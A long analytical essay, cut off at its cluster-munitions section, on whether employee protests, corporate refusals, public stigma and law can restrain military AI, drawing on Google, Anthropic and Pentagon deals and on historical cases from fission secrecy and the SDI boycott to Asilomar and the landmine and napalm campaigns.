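# Can ethical and reputational pressure restrain military AI?

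## What is to be restrained, and how pressure could restrain it

Military AI is any artificial intelligence that armed forces or military intelligence services use, from logistics software and image analysis to weapons. Much of it now comes from companies that sell mainly to civilians, so people outside the armed forces may have some influence over how soldiers use it. Scientists can decline the work, employees can protest, companies can refuse contracts, customers can leave, and campaigners can press governments for new laws. Such pressure might restrain military AI, or it might only change who supplies it.

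Google's record includes evidence that pressure can restrain military AI and evidence that it can fail. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter against Google's part in Project Maven, a US Department of Defense (Pentagon) programme for analysing drone footage with AI. Google then decided not to renew the contract, as Castelino reported in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018). In April 2026 Google signed a much broader agreement, which allows its Gemini models to be used in classified military work for any lawful purpose. According to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, more than 560 employees had published a letter against such a deal hours before the agreement was reported.

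### One model, many uses

By then, the employees wanted to withhold something different. Project Maven was a specific job for one customer, whereas Gemini is a general-purpose model. It is an extreme case of dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military uses, so that civilian progress also adds to military capability. Most dual-use goods need some conversion for military use, such as armouring a lorry or fitting a warhead to a drone. A large language model needs much less, because it takes instructions in ordinary language. The same model can draft an email or sort intelligence reports by urgency, with only the instructions and data changed. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* makes this point about the US company Anthropic's model Claude, which supported American targeting in Iran in 2026 and which children use for book reports.

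Military and civilian AI are not always the same, because suppliers make special military versions of their models and language models are no use for some military jobs. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a Google DeepMind researcher says that models like Gemini are too slow and too large to run inside something like a drone.

Still, it is harder for engineers to refuse military work when a model is general-purpose. An engineer who objected to targeting could stay off Project Maven and work on something else at Google, but one who makes Gemini better at reading long documents improves it for every user, including the Pentagon, and has no separate military part to withhold. The DeepMind researcher worried about this, telling Nolan that "the things I've pushed to improve might be used in very different ways".

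### Weapons, targeting software and office work

People who argue about military AI often have quite different things in mind. At one end of the range are autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. This definition is close to the wording of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), though states have not agreed on an international definition. Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what the human does, however sophisticated the machine is, so a guided missile that steers itself to a target a person chose is only semi-autonomous.

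The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that US policy does not ban autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that review when there is an urgent military need.

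In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande give Russia's V2U drone as a concrete example. Autonomy is attractive because an ordinary drone needs a constant link to its operator, and an enemy can disable the drone by jamming that link. Bondar and Mande are inconsistent about how far Russia has got. They write in one passage that nobody has yet fielded a drone that does everything for itself, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

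A decision-support system is software that analyses data or proposes targets while a person formally decides. *What you need to know about artificial intelligence in armed conflict*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of image recognition that picks out military objects in drone footage and recommends them as targets. The best-known real case is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior US officials said it identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons in the air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026.

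Zhou (2024), a legal adviser at the ICRC, argued that the way these systems work can erode the human judgement they are supposed to assist. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, or one every 86 seconds on average, according to a Washington Post figure cited in The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). Officers may have had longer than that to consider each target, since many people work in parallel and planners may have prepared targets beforehand, but the pace gives some support to Zhou's concern.

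The software can also come very close to firing the weapon itself. After conversations with Palantir's representatives, Rozouvan, in *Special Report*, described a set-up in which an operator approves a target and the system then connects sensor to weapon by itself. Removing that one approval would turn the decision-support system into an autonomous weapon, with no new hardware. Bondar and Mande therefore want the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon to include any software that can select and engage targets without a human operator, whether it runs inside a munition or commands one. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also treats the definition as unsettled and in need of an update.

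The definition of "autonomous weapons" matters because a company that refuses to supply them may be relying on a term its customer can define. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise its directive on autonomy, and ordered a review every year.

Back-office work is probably the largest use of military AI by number of users. GenAI.mil, a Pentagon portal to commercial models, opened in December 2025 with Gemini and later added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that it grew from 80,000 users in December to 1.5 million by June 2026. By the end of August it had 1.7 million users out of a workforce of about 3 million, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* describes the work as mostly administrative, such as writing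 job descriptions. A contracting officer at Fort Hood in Texas uses the portal to speed up contract support.

Few people resign because the military uses AI for office work such as writing job descriptions. But that work brings a supplier's models, staff and contracts into the military, and a later agreement can build on them to widen the uses. Google's 2026 deal, for example, amended an existing contract, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

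### From the researcher to the armed force

Several groups handle a model before an armed force uses it. Researchers and engineers at a company train it. The company sells access, commonly through an API, an interface that lets other software send the model requests and receive answers. A cloud provider may then run the model on servers cleared for secret data, or a defence contractor may build it into a larger product.

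Claude's use in the Iran campaign shows how indirect the path from developer to military user can be. Anthropic made the model, but according to The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026), the US military probably accessed it through Palantir's platforms, which combine streams of intelligence and let analysts query a language model. US Central Command was using Claude for planning and targeting support hours after the Trump administration had ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. If the government could not stop using the model overnight, a supplier two steps away may have even less control over how the military uses it. Google's 2026 agreement is more direct because it gives the Pentagon itself API access.

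A model can also reach the military by a much shorter path. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it without its maker's consent, so after release the maker can't prevent military use by refusing a sale. The White House memorandum directs national security agencies to adapt "commercial or open-source AI technologies", so the Pentagon is considering this route.

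Each kind of pressure acts at a different point on the path.

Researchers can apply pressure at the start by withholding their labour from the company that needs them. They can resign, decline a project, or sign a petition that carries an implied threat to leave. The strength of this pressure depends on how hard they are to replace and whether they know what the company is selling. The DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues had not heard of the 2026 deal.

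Companies can withhold supply at the point of sale. They can stay out of a project, as Google did in February 2026 when it left a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone swarms after an internal ethics review, The Next Web reported. They can also offer a product with limits on its use. Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over such limits in 2026, when Anthropic would not accept an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the military use a model for anything the law allows, with no further limits from the supplier. Companies may act to protect themselves as well as from conscience. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* warns technology firms that their infrastructure can become a lawful military target if a warring party uses it to make an effective contribution to military action.

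Public shame can fall on anyone along the path whose name is known, including the state at the end of it. It works mostly by prompting other actions, such as resignations or cancelled subscriptions. Losing customers and investors hurts a company in proportion to its civilian business, so a consumer brand is more vulnerable than a contractor that sells mainly to armed forces. In 2026, for example, OpenAI accepted Pentagon terms that Anthropic had refused, some customers boycotted ChatGPT, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it, according to Nolan.

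Law is the only pressure that can bind an armed force directly, whoever supplies it. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organisations that have called for a ban on autonomous weapons. In the United States, a Senate committee approved draft rules on autonomous weapons and military AI in the summer of 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes their path through Congress as uncertain, and the House version defers more to the Pentagon.

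The US government can also put pressure on companies, and one that withholds supply now risks its other government business. The White House memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system on which US forces depend, and to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against that policy. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, note that observers largely see the contract provision as a response to the fight with Anthropic.

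### Five outcomes

Pressure along this path can produce five results. A campaign may reach several of them, or none.

1. The refuser no longer takes part. An employee resigns, or a company drops a contract.
2. The terms of supply change. The military still gets the product, under different limits.
3. A project takes longer or costs more than it otherwise would have.
4. A capability goes unbuilt or unused.
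5. A lasting norm or law results.

These outcomes do not have to happen in order. A treaty can come about even if no supplier has refused anything, and a company that stays to bargain over terms gives up outcome 1 to get outcome 2.

Some effects of pressure are much easier to establish than others. A resignation or a lapsed contract is easy to confirm, but its scope is often narrow. When Google gave up Project Maven, The Intercept (2018) reported that the company had made no commitment to forgo other military AI contracts. Changed terms need closer reading, because wording can change without binding anybody. Google's 2026 agreement states that its models should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Judging delay or added cost requires some idea of the original schedule or budget.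 A norm has to outlast the campaign that produced it. Google's public pledge of 2018 not to develop AI for weapons lasted until February 2025.

A company's withdrawal (outcome 1) does not ensure that the military goes without the technology (outcome 4). The 2018 protest over Project Maven achieved only the first. Google left, but the programme continued, and Palantir's Maven Smart System grew out of it, according to Vision of Humanity. In March 2026 the Pentagon made that system a formal programme of record. By 9 April US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in the Iran campaign, with the system at the centre of their targeting.

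The general reason is replacement, which means that refused work goes to another person, company or country. The military loses only the difference between what the refuser would have supplied and what the next supplier provides, and only for as long as that difference lasts. It loses almost nothing if an equally good substitute is available the next day. If the refuser was a year ahead of everybody else, the military may lose up to a year, which is outcome 3 and can matter a lot in a war. Outcome 4 requires every capable supplier to decline the work, or the armed force itself to hold back.

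The absence of a military AI capability does not by itself show that pressure prevented it. There is no known drone with Gemini aboard choosing its own targets, but the DeepMind researcher's explanation was that the model is too big and too slow, which would have kept it out of drones even if nobody at Google had protested. Weapons also fail to appear because they cost too much, because a rival design wins, or because no general wants them. Some that seem absent may exist in secret. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior Pentagon officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing autonomous weapons or already has them.

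To credit pressure with outcome 4, one would want evidence that the capability was feasible at the time, that someone with money wanted it, and that the people who decided against it did so because of the pressure. Evidence of that motive is usually the hardest to get, because it tends to be in minutes and private letters, which governments and companies may keep closed for decades.

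## When scientists withheld their work: fission, missile defence and genetics

Many of the letters and minutes on nuclear fission are now open, so historians can follow the first attempt to withhold the science almost day by day. Physicists failed to keep their fission research secret in 1939, succeeded in 1940, and in 1945 failed to influence how the United States used the bomb. This record only partly supports the common view that the history of scientists and weapons is a series of defeats, with the atomic bomb as the main example.

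### The secret that got out in 1939

In December 1938, scientists discovered fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus, such as uranium's, after a neutron strikes it. If each split released enough neutrons to cause further splits, the resulting chain reaction might power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only among themselves, according to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Leading British physicists thought that his chain reaction would not work and that secrecy was alien to science.

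Szilard called for secrecy again in New York in January 1939. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" Szilard then wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose group he guessed was working on fission. He said that physicists might have to stop publishing, and that he would cable if his colleagues agreed to do so. Fermi also wrote to Joliot that week but didn't mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the Paris group assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

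Physicists at Columbia had also found that fission releases neutrons, and Szilard and Edward Teller had just talked Fermi into delaying the Columbia papers. Szilard thought secrecy could still help, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, which determines whether a chain reaction can keep going. His friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris on 31 March to propose a scheme. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for being first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

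The scheme came close to working. Two prominent British physicists backed it, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. A rival group in Washington promised to hold back its future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important American physics papers, joined in. Only Joliot's team in Paris had yet to agree. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his team found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Coming second might also cost them the money they needed to develop nuclear power, and a mistaken American press release had suggested that the Washington group had already beaten them to their discovery. Like Fermi and Bohr, they thought a bomb was many years off, if it was possible at all.

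Joliot cabled in early April: "QUESTION STUDIED MY OPINION IS TO PUBLISH NOW". Later that month *Nature* printed his group's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the French paper set off official research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. The attempt to withhold the results therefore reached none of the five outcomes, even though only two laboratories had been doing the crucial experiment.

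### The secret that held in 1940, and the graphite story

War changed the physicists' minds, though slowly in the United States, which was still neutral. The American government showed little interest, and in April 1940 an admiral at a meeting of its uranium committee suggested that the scientists censor themselves if they felt the need. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of 1945, Smyth explains that American-born physicists were so unused to military work that a small foreign-born group had to push for both secrecy and funding.

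Szilard had already held back his paper on reactor design. In May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would make a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. In June two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, published the first step of the process Turner had described, without seeing its connection to a bomb. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had just joined a National Research Council committee, wrote to ask journal editors to send him any paper on fission before printing it. He expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. Within weeks, according to Weart, his committee completely controlled what American journals printed on fission.

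The physicists kept results from a foreign enemy while continuing the research themselves. Judged by the five outcomes, they could at most have delayed a German bomb, and for decades one withheld measurement looked like proof that they had.

A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The two practical choices for natural uranium were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and was very scarce. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague finally persuaded him to keep it secret. In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured much higher absorption in German graphite, and the Germans then relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thought that publishing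 the American result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

More recent work makes this unlikely. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) recalculates the wartime measurements with modern data. Physicists express the chance that a nucleus captures a neutron as an area, here in millibarns. A German colleague of Bothe's had calculated that a carbon-moderated reactor could not work above 7.8, and Bothe measured 9.2 for his graphite. His figure was partly wrong because German and American physicists both used an incorrect value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, which inflated their results by about a fifth. The corrected figure for his graphite is 7.7, compared with 4.1 for the graphite the Americans used in 1942. A reactor built from the German graphite would have been impractically large.

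The difference came from boron, a strong neutron absorber that contaminated the German graphite. The Americans made their graphite from an unusually clean petroleum coke they had found in Pennsylvania, whereas Germany had lost its American coke imports in January 1940 and was short of coke even for steel. Lack of information was a smaller problem, because Werner Heisenberg had predicted in 1939 the same low figure for pure carbon that Fermi later kept secret, and Wilhelm Hanle reported the boron in April 1941. Fermi's figure might have made the Germans more confident about carbon, but it would not have given them cleaner coke.

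Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) report in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that German physicists read the Berkeley paper that escaped the secrecy, and that it corrected Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker's idea about which new element might fuel a bomb. The Berkeley paper had no effect on the German project, and a German army review in February 1942 mentioned the element only in an appendix. On this account, Germany never started a bomb programme, so secrecy had little to delay. If the secrecy about graphite held anybody up, it may have been the British, who followed the exiled French physicists in regarding carbon as a poor choice.

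### Too late to withhold anything: 1945

By June 1945 the American bomb was weeks from its first test, and the physicists who had made it possible had already given the government most of the work they could have withheld. That month, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, sent the government *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), which advised against a surprise attack on Japan and proposed showing the bomb to the world's representatives in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control, and that an arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

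The argument was good, but it had almost no chance of being heard. The government's Interim Committee had already recommended, on 1 June, using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) recounts how James Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide falsely told him that Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, was out of town. Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the Chicago work, attached a note to the report complaining that it ignored the lives the bomb might save.

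Other scientists also disagreed with Franck. The Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee's *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945) found "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", and added that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems. Szilard then organised a petition, which 69 people signed in Chicago and 67 at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee. Neither Stimson nor President Truman saw it before Hiroshima. Franck's committee became the core of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which campaigned on nuclear weapons for decades, but the scientists did not influence the decision to use the bomb.

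Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico, left the project. He had joined because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first. According to his 1985 account, reprinted in *Rotblat Account*, he asked to leave in late 1944, when he learned that the Germans had given up trying to build one. The security service produced a file accusing him of being a Soviet spy. Its chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

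Rotblat is often described as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports a more complicated account by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown. Brown argues that the British partly pushed Rotblat out, because he had kept his Polish citizenship and they wanted to calm an American row over foreigners on their team. Rotblat also spent some years afterwards teaching nuclear physics to people bound for Britain's own atomic programme. On either account, his departure achieved outcome 1, because one man stopped working on the bomb. The order to keep quiet reduced any chance that others would follow him.

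He wrote that most of the scientists had no qualms and were content to let others decide what to do with their work. Among those who did have qualms, the most common reason he gave for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

### The boycott of Star Wars

The next large refusal was over a weapon that did not yet exist. In 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". Its managers began recruiting university scientists in spring 1985 and quickly received some 3,000 inquiries. When they publicly described this as overwhelming enthusiasm, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois started a pledge against SDI.

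Signatories promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", as quoted by the American Physical Society. They were withholding their reputations as well as their labour. They argued that the programme was seeking prestigious institutions to win support in Congress, and that anyone who took its money would give it legitimacy it didn't deserve.

The pledge did well as a petition. Physics Today reported that by May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, with majorities in 59 physics research departments. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* reported that 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments had signed. The organiser John Kogut later counted nearly 7,000 signatories in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*. A similar British pledge drew signatures from 545 of the 1,051 scientists in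 the departments it reached, according to Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research*. By comparison, a committee of scientists in favour of SDI had about 90 members.

These numbers overstate what the programme lost, because many signatories sacrificed nothing by refusing. A cosmologist with no interest in lasers or rocket tracking, for example, could sign without giving up any funding. The programme also depended much more on weapons laboratories and defence contractors than on universities, and thousands of academics had already asked about its funding. Congress gave SDI less than Reagan requested but kept increasing its budget for several years. The boycott clearly reached outcome 1. It may have made some university research slower or more expensive, but we can't tell from the signature counts.

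Some critics of SDI disliked the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Jack Ruina expressed deep concerns about the programme's goals but warned against pressuring colleagues over whose money they took.

The shield that Reagan described was never built, and the boycott was at most a small part of the reason. Many physicists thought the shield could not work. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported a poll of 549 physicists, 67% of whom thought it very unlikely that the system could protect the whole US population. In 1987 a study group of the American Physical Society concluded that at least another decade of research was needed to learn whether laser and particle-beam weapons could provide such a defence. The collapse of the Soviet Union then removed the main reason for the shield. The Clinton administration closed the programme in 1993 but kept a smaller missile-defence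 effort.

The boycott's effect is hard to separate from that of the technical criticism, because many of the same people were behind both, and scientists who signed the pledge were also calling the programme's science dubious. The organisers hoped to influence Congress, and the support of a majority of the leading physics departments probably made the technical doubts harder for politicians to dismiss. But Congress was also trying to cut the deficit in those years, which would have limited SDI's funding anyway. The boycott did not create a lasting norm against missile shields either. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new one, including interceptors in space.

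### A pause in genetics, and a secret weapons programme

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA that is the basis of genetic engineering. Some biologists worried that a cancer gene or a drug-resistance gene might escape from the laboratory inside a common microbe. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) traces these fears and the first commercial hopes for gene cloning to the same experiment.

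In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg met a small group of colleagues, including James Watson, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They published a letter in *Science* that July asking researchers everywhere to hold off until an international conference could assess the risks. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on safety rules under which most of the work could resume.

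This was a success, although it did not end the argument. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes the public outcry and threats of regulation that followed, and how Berg was later asked whether he regretted speaking up. In terms of the five outcomes, the biologists delayed their own research by about seven months and helped to create lasting safety rules. They did not restrain any armed force and had not tried to; the organisers left biological warfare off the agenda.

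The Soviet Union was by then applying the same science to weapons. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in April 1972 it joined the Soviet Union and other countries in signing a treaty that banned them. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that the Soviet Union decided to expand its programme massively at the end of 1971, a few months before the signing. The treaty came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. Britain's original draft provided for inspections, but the superpowers removed them. The Soviet programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, with plants that could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

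Soviet scientists helped to bring this about. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes much of it to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and Ovchinnikov seems to have seen weapons as the way to get money for it. In a possibly apocryphal remark, he said that the Party would pay nothing for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed named him as the most influential advocate. He still needed the support of the General Staff, which had its own reasons for wanting the weapons. Many Soviet officials doubted that the Americans had stopped their programme, and the KGB told weapons scientists that it was continuing.

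Refusal was almost impossible inside such a system, but Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its main laboratories, damaged the programme by defecting to Britain in October 1989 and telling officials there what he knew. The American and British governments then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev as many as fifteen times to close the programme, without success. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. The civilian facilities later turned to legitimate research with Western help, but three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

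### What the partial successes shared

Scientists have sometimes succeeded in holding back their work, as with Breit's censorship in 1940 and Berg's pause in 1974. The two cases had several things in common. Only a modest number of laboratories could do the work, and most of the people running them knew one another. The sacrifice was temporary, since the physicists could expect to publish later and the biologists resumed their experiments within a year. The scientists who had to hold back were also frightened themselves, the physicists of Hitler getting a bomb and the biologists of a dangerous microbe in their own laboratories.

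The small number of physicists was clearly not enough by itself, because the 1939 scheme failed. By the summer of 1940 France was falling, and physicists who had thought secrecy absurd had come to accept it. It also helped that almost every important American physics paper passed through one editor's office, so Breit did not have to persuade each physicist separately.

A less flattering explanation for both successes is that neither deprived a government of work it wanted. The US government had little interest in fission in early 1940 and later benefited from the secrecy. It was not asking for the experiments that Berg's group paused. When a government did want the work, as with the bomb in 1945, SDI and the Soviet programme, it found enough other scientists willing to do it.

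AI research has some of the features that helped earlier scientists withhold their work. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, and their senior researchers often know one another. But an armed force may not need the most capable model, and far more people can adapt an open-weight model than could run a fission experiment in 1940. AI researchers can also post their papers online without an editor's permission, so no one is in an obvious position to hold papers back as Breit did. Companies keep many of their methods secret, but mainly from competitors, and they can still sell the finished model to the military.

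A bigger problem is that a pause is temporary. It can end when a conference has agreed on safety rules or a war is over, but armed forces will want better software for as long as they exist, so a researcher who objects to military AI would have to refuse indefinitely. Fear of a common enemy can also undermine restraint. It persuaded physicists to withhold their results in 1940, but it also led Rotblat and many others to help build the bomb. An American engineer who fears China's military AI has a similar reason to help the Pentagon.

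A shared hazard is a more promising basis for restraint. Many AI researchers worry about a model escaping its developers' control, and a pause over that danger would be much like Berg's, since an accident could hurt the people who caused it. Targeting software is harder to stop this way because the people most at risk from it are usually far from the laboratory.

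## When makers of condemned weapons were shamed: napalm, landmines and cluster munitions

Napalm, landmines and cluster munitions also hurt people who lived far from the manufacturers. Campaigners tried to make that harm feel less remote by showing the makers, their investors and the public pictures of the burned and maimed. They hoped to create a stigma, a shared judgement that a weapon is illegitimate, which would damage the reputation of anyone who made or used it. Several companies stopped making these weapons. The effect on armed forces depended much more on what governments did, and some governments have recently reversed their positions.

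### Dow and napalm

Napalm is a jellied fuel that sticks to skin as it burns. American forces had used it since the Second World War. In 1965 Dow Chemical won an Air Force contract to make a new formulation. Dow's small plant in Torrance, California, soon produced nearly all the napalm that US forces used in Vietnam, according to TIME's *Students Ire Against Fire*.

According to The Pop History Dig, protesters first gathered at Dow's New York offices in May 1966. Students at Berkeley marched that October, and in January 1967 the magazine *Ramparts* printed colour photographs of mutilated Vietnamese victims. The campus protests focused on Dow's recruiters, the part of the company students could reach. At Harvard, students barricaded a Dow laboratory director in a conference room for seven hours. At the University of Wisconsin in October 1967, police clubbed demonstrators at a sit-in where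 75 protesters and 10 officers were injured, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *US Students Campaign to Stop Dow Chemical Company From Manufacturing Napalm*.

Dow had little money at stake. TIME's *Corporations* put napalm at about half of one per cent of the company's $1.6 billion in annual sales, or roughly $8 million, and The Pop History Dig cites an estimate of no more than $5 million in any year. The damage to Dow's name was much larger, though recruitment held steady throughout. The company complained that the publicity "fixes us in the public mind only as the company that makes napalm". It defended making napalm, saying that it was doing its duty to the country and had no say in how the military used what it bought. In May 1968 student and clergy groups arranged a lecture for Dow's board on what napalm does to people, and the board then voted to renew the contract.

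Dow stopped making napalm in 1969 because it lost the bidding for the next contract. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, it is unclear whether the stigma had anything to do with this. Dow could have bid high on purpose so that it could stop without seeming to give in, but that is speculation. Dow publicized the change so little that students at Notre Dame locked up one of its recruiters over napalm months later.

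Another bidder won the contract that Dow lost, and South Vietnamese aircraft were still dropping napalm in June 1972, when Nick Ut photographed a burned girl running from her village. The eventual law was weaker than the protesters wanted. In 1980 states agreed to restrict the use of incendiary weapons near civilians, in a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. The protocol does not ban making napalm. The campaign against Dow therefore reached outcome 1 at most, and perhaps not even that, since Dow may have left for ordinary commercial reasons.

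### A Motorola chip in a Cambodian minefield

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or touches a tripwire, and it may do so decades after the soldiers have left. In 1995 a film crew in Cambodia filmed a Khmer Rouge guerrilla opening a Chinese-made mine that contained a Motorola chip. Motorola, an electronics company, began to investigate its exports. Human Rights Watch then told the company that American mines also contained its parts, and an internal audit confirmed this. In July 1996 Motorola promised to "do everything reasonably possible" to avoid knowingly selling parts for antipersonnel mines, and it sent its subsidiaries a forty-page compliance manual. It said it had an obligation to help eliminate the weapon.

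Most of the other suppliers were unknown to the public, because no American company made a mine from beginning to end. The Pentagon hired a main contractor, which bought parts from many smaller firms. Human Rights Watch traced these firms partly through invoices disclosed in a lawsuit. Its report *Exposing the Source* (1997) named 47 companies, more than twice as many as the Pentagon had acknowledged. Before publication, the organization wrote to each company, asking it to renounce the work and warning that it would otherwise face a "stigmatization" campaign. Seventeen companies renounced future involvement, seventeen declined in writing, and thirteen did not answer.

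Motorola seems to have influenced the other sixteen companies, since many of them copied its wording. Plastic Products, a small Minnesota company, said it would return the tools for moulding mine parts to its customer. Dyno Nobel at first reserved the right to supply parts again. The Norwegian government owned most of Dyno Nobel's parent company and had banned mine production at home, and Norwegian journalists asked whether it would let an American subsidiary get round that ban. Dyno Nobel renounced the work within days.

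The companies that refused included General Electric, Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and Alliant Techsystems. Alliant had the most to lose, with $336 million in contracts for mines, including antitank mines, between 1985 and 1995. It argued that its mines destroyed themselves after a set time and so had not contributed to the humanitarian problem. Vishay, which made standard electronic parts, said that it "cannot control the end use of our components". AAI, a defence contractor, said it had no intention of making mines but asked Human Rights Watch not to list it among the companies that had renounced them. AAI may have worried more about its reputation with the Pentagon than with the public.

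The seventeen companies that agreed gave up very little. According to Human Rights Watch, mines were not a significant part of any US company's income. American production appears to have ended in November 1996, and the Pentagon, which already had about 14 million antipersonnel mines, planned to buy no more until at least 2004. So the campaign reached outcome 1 when the military did not need the suppliers, and then stalled. Of the 30 companies that had refused or stayed silent, 28 still had not renounced the work in March 1998, according to Multinational Monitor (1998).

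Governments began to act before Motorola did. In October 1992 the United States suspended exports of antipersonnel mines, over the objections of Alliant, which claimed that American producers could lose at least $500 million in foreign sales. In December 1997 governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of these mines. According to Human Rights Watch, states had never before outlawed an entire weapon system in widespread use.

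The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, arguing that it needed mines on the Korean peninsula. Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that it still produced no new mines and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. This is good evidence that the treaty and the stigma around mines influenced a government the treaty did not bind. The component makers' pledges probably contributed little.

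Casualties seem to have fallen a great deal. In 1997 Human Rights Watch estimated that there were about 26,000 victims a year. For 2025 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines recorded 6,929 casualties from mines and unexploded ordnance, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The size of the fall is uncertain because the earlier figure was a rough estimate and the later one counts only recorded cases.

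### Cluster munitions and their investors

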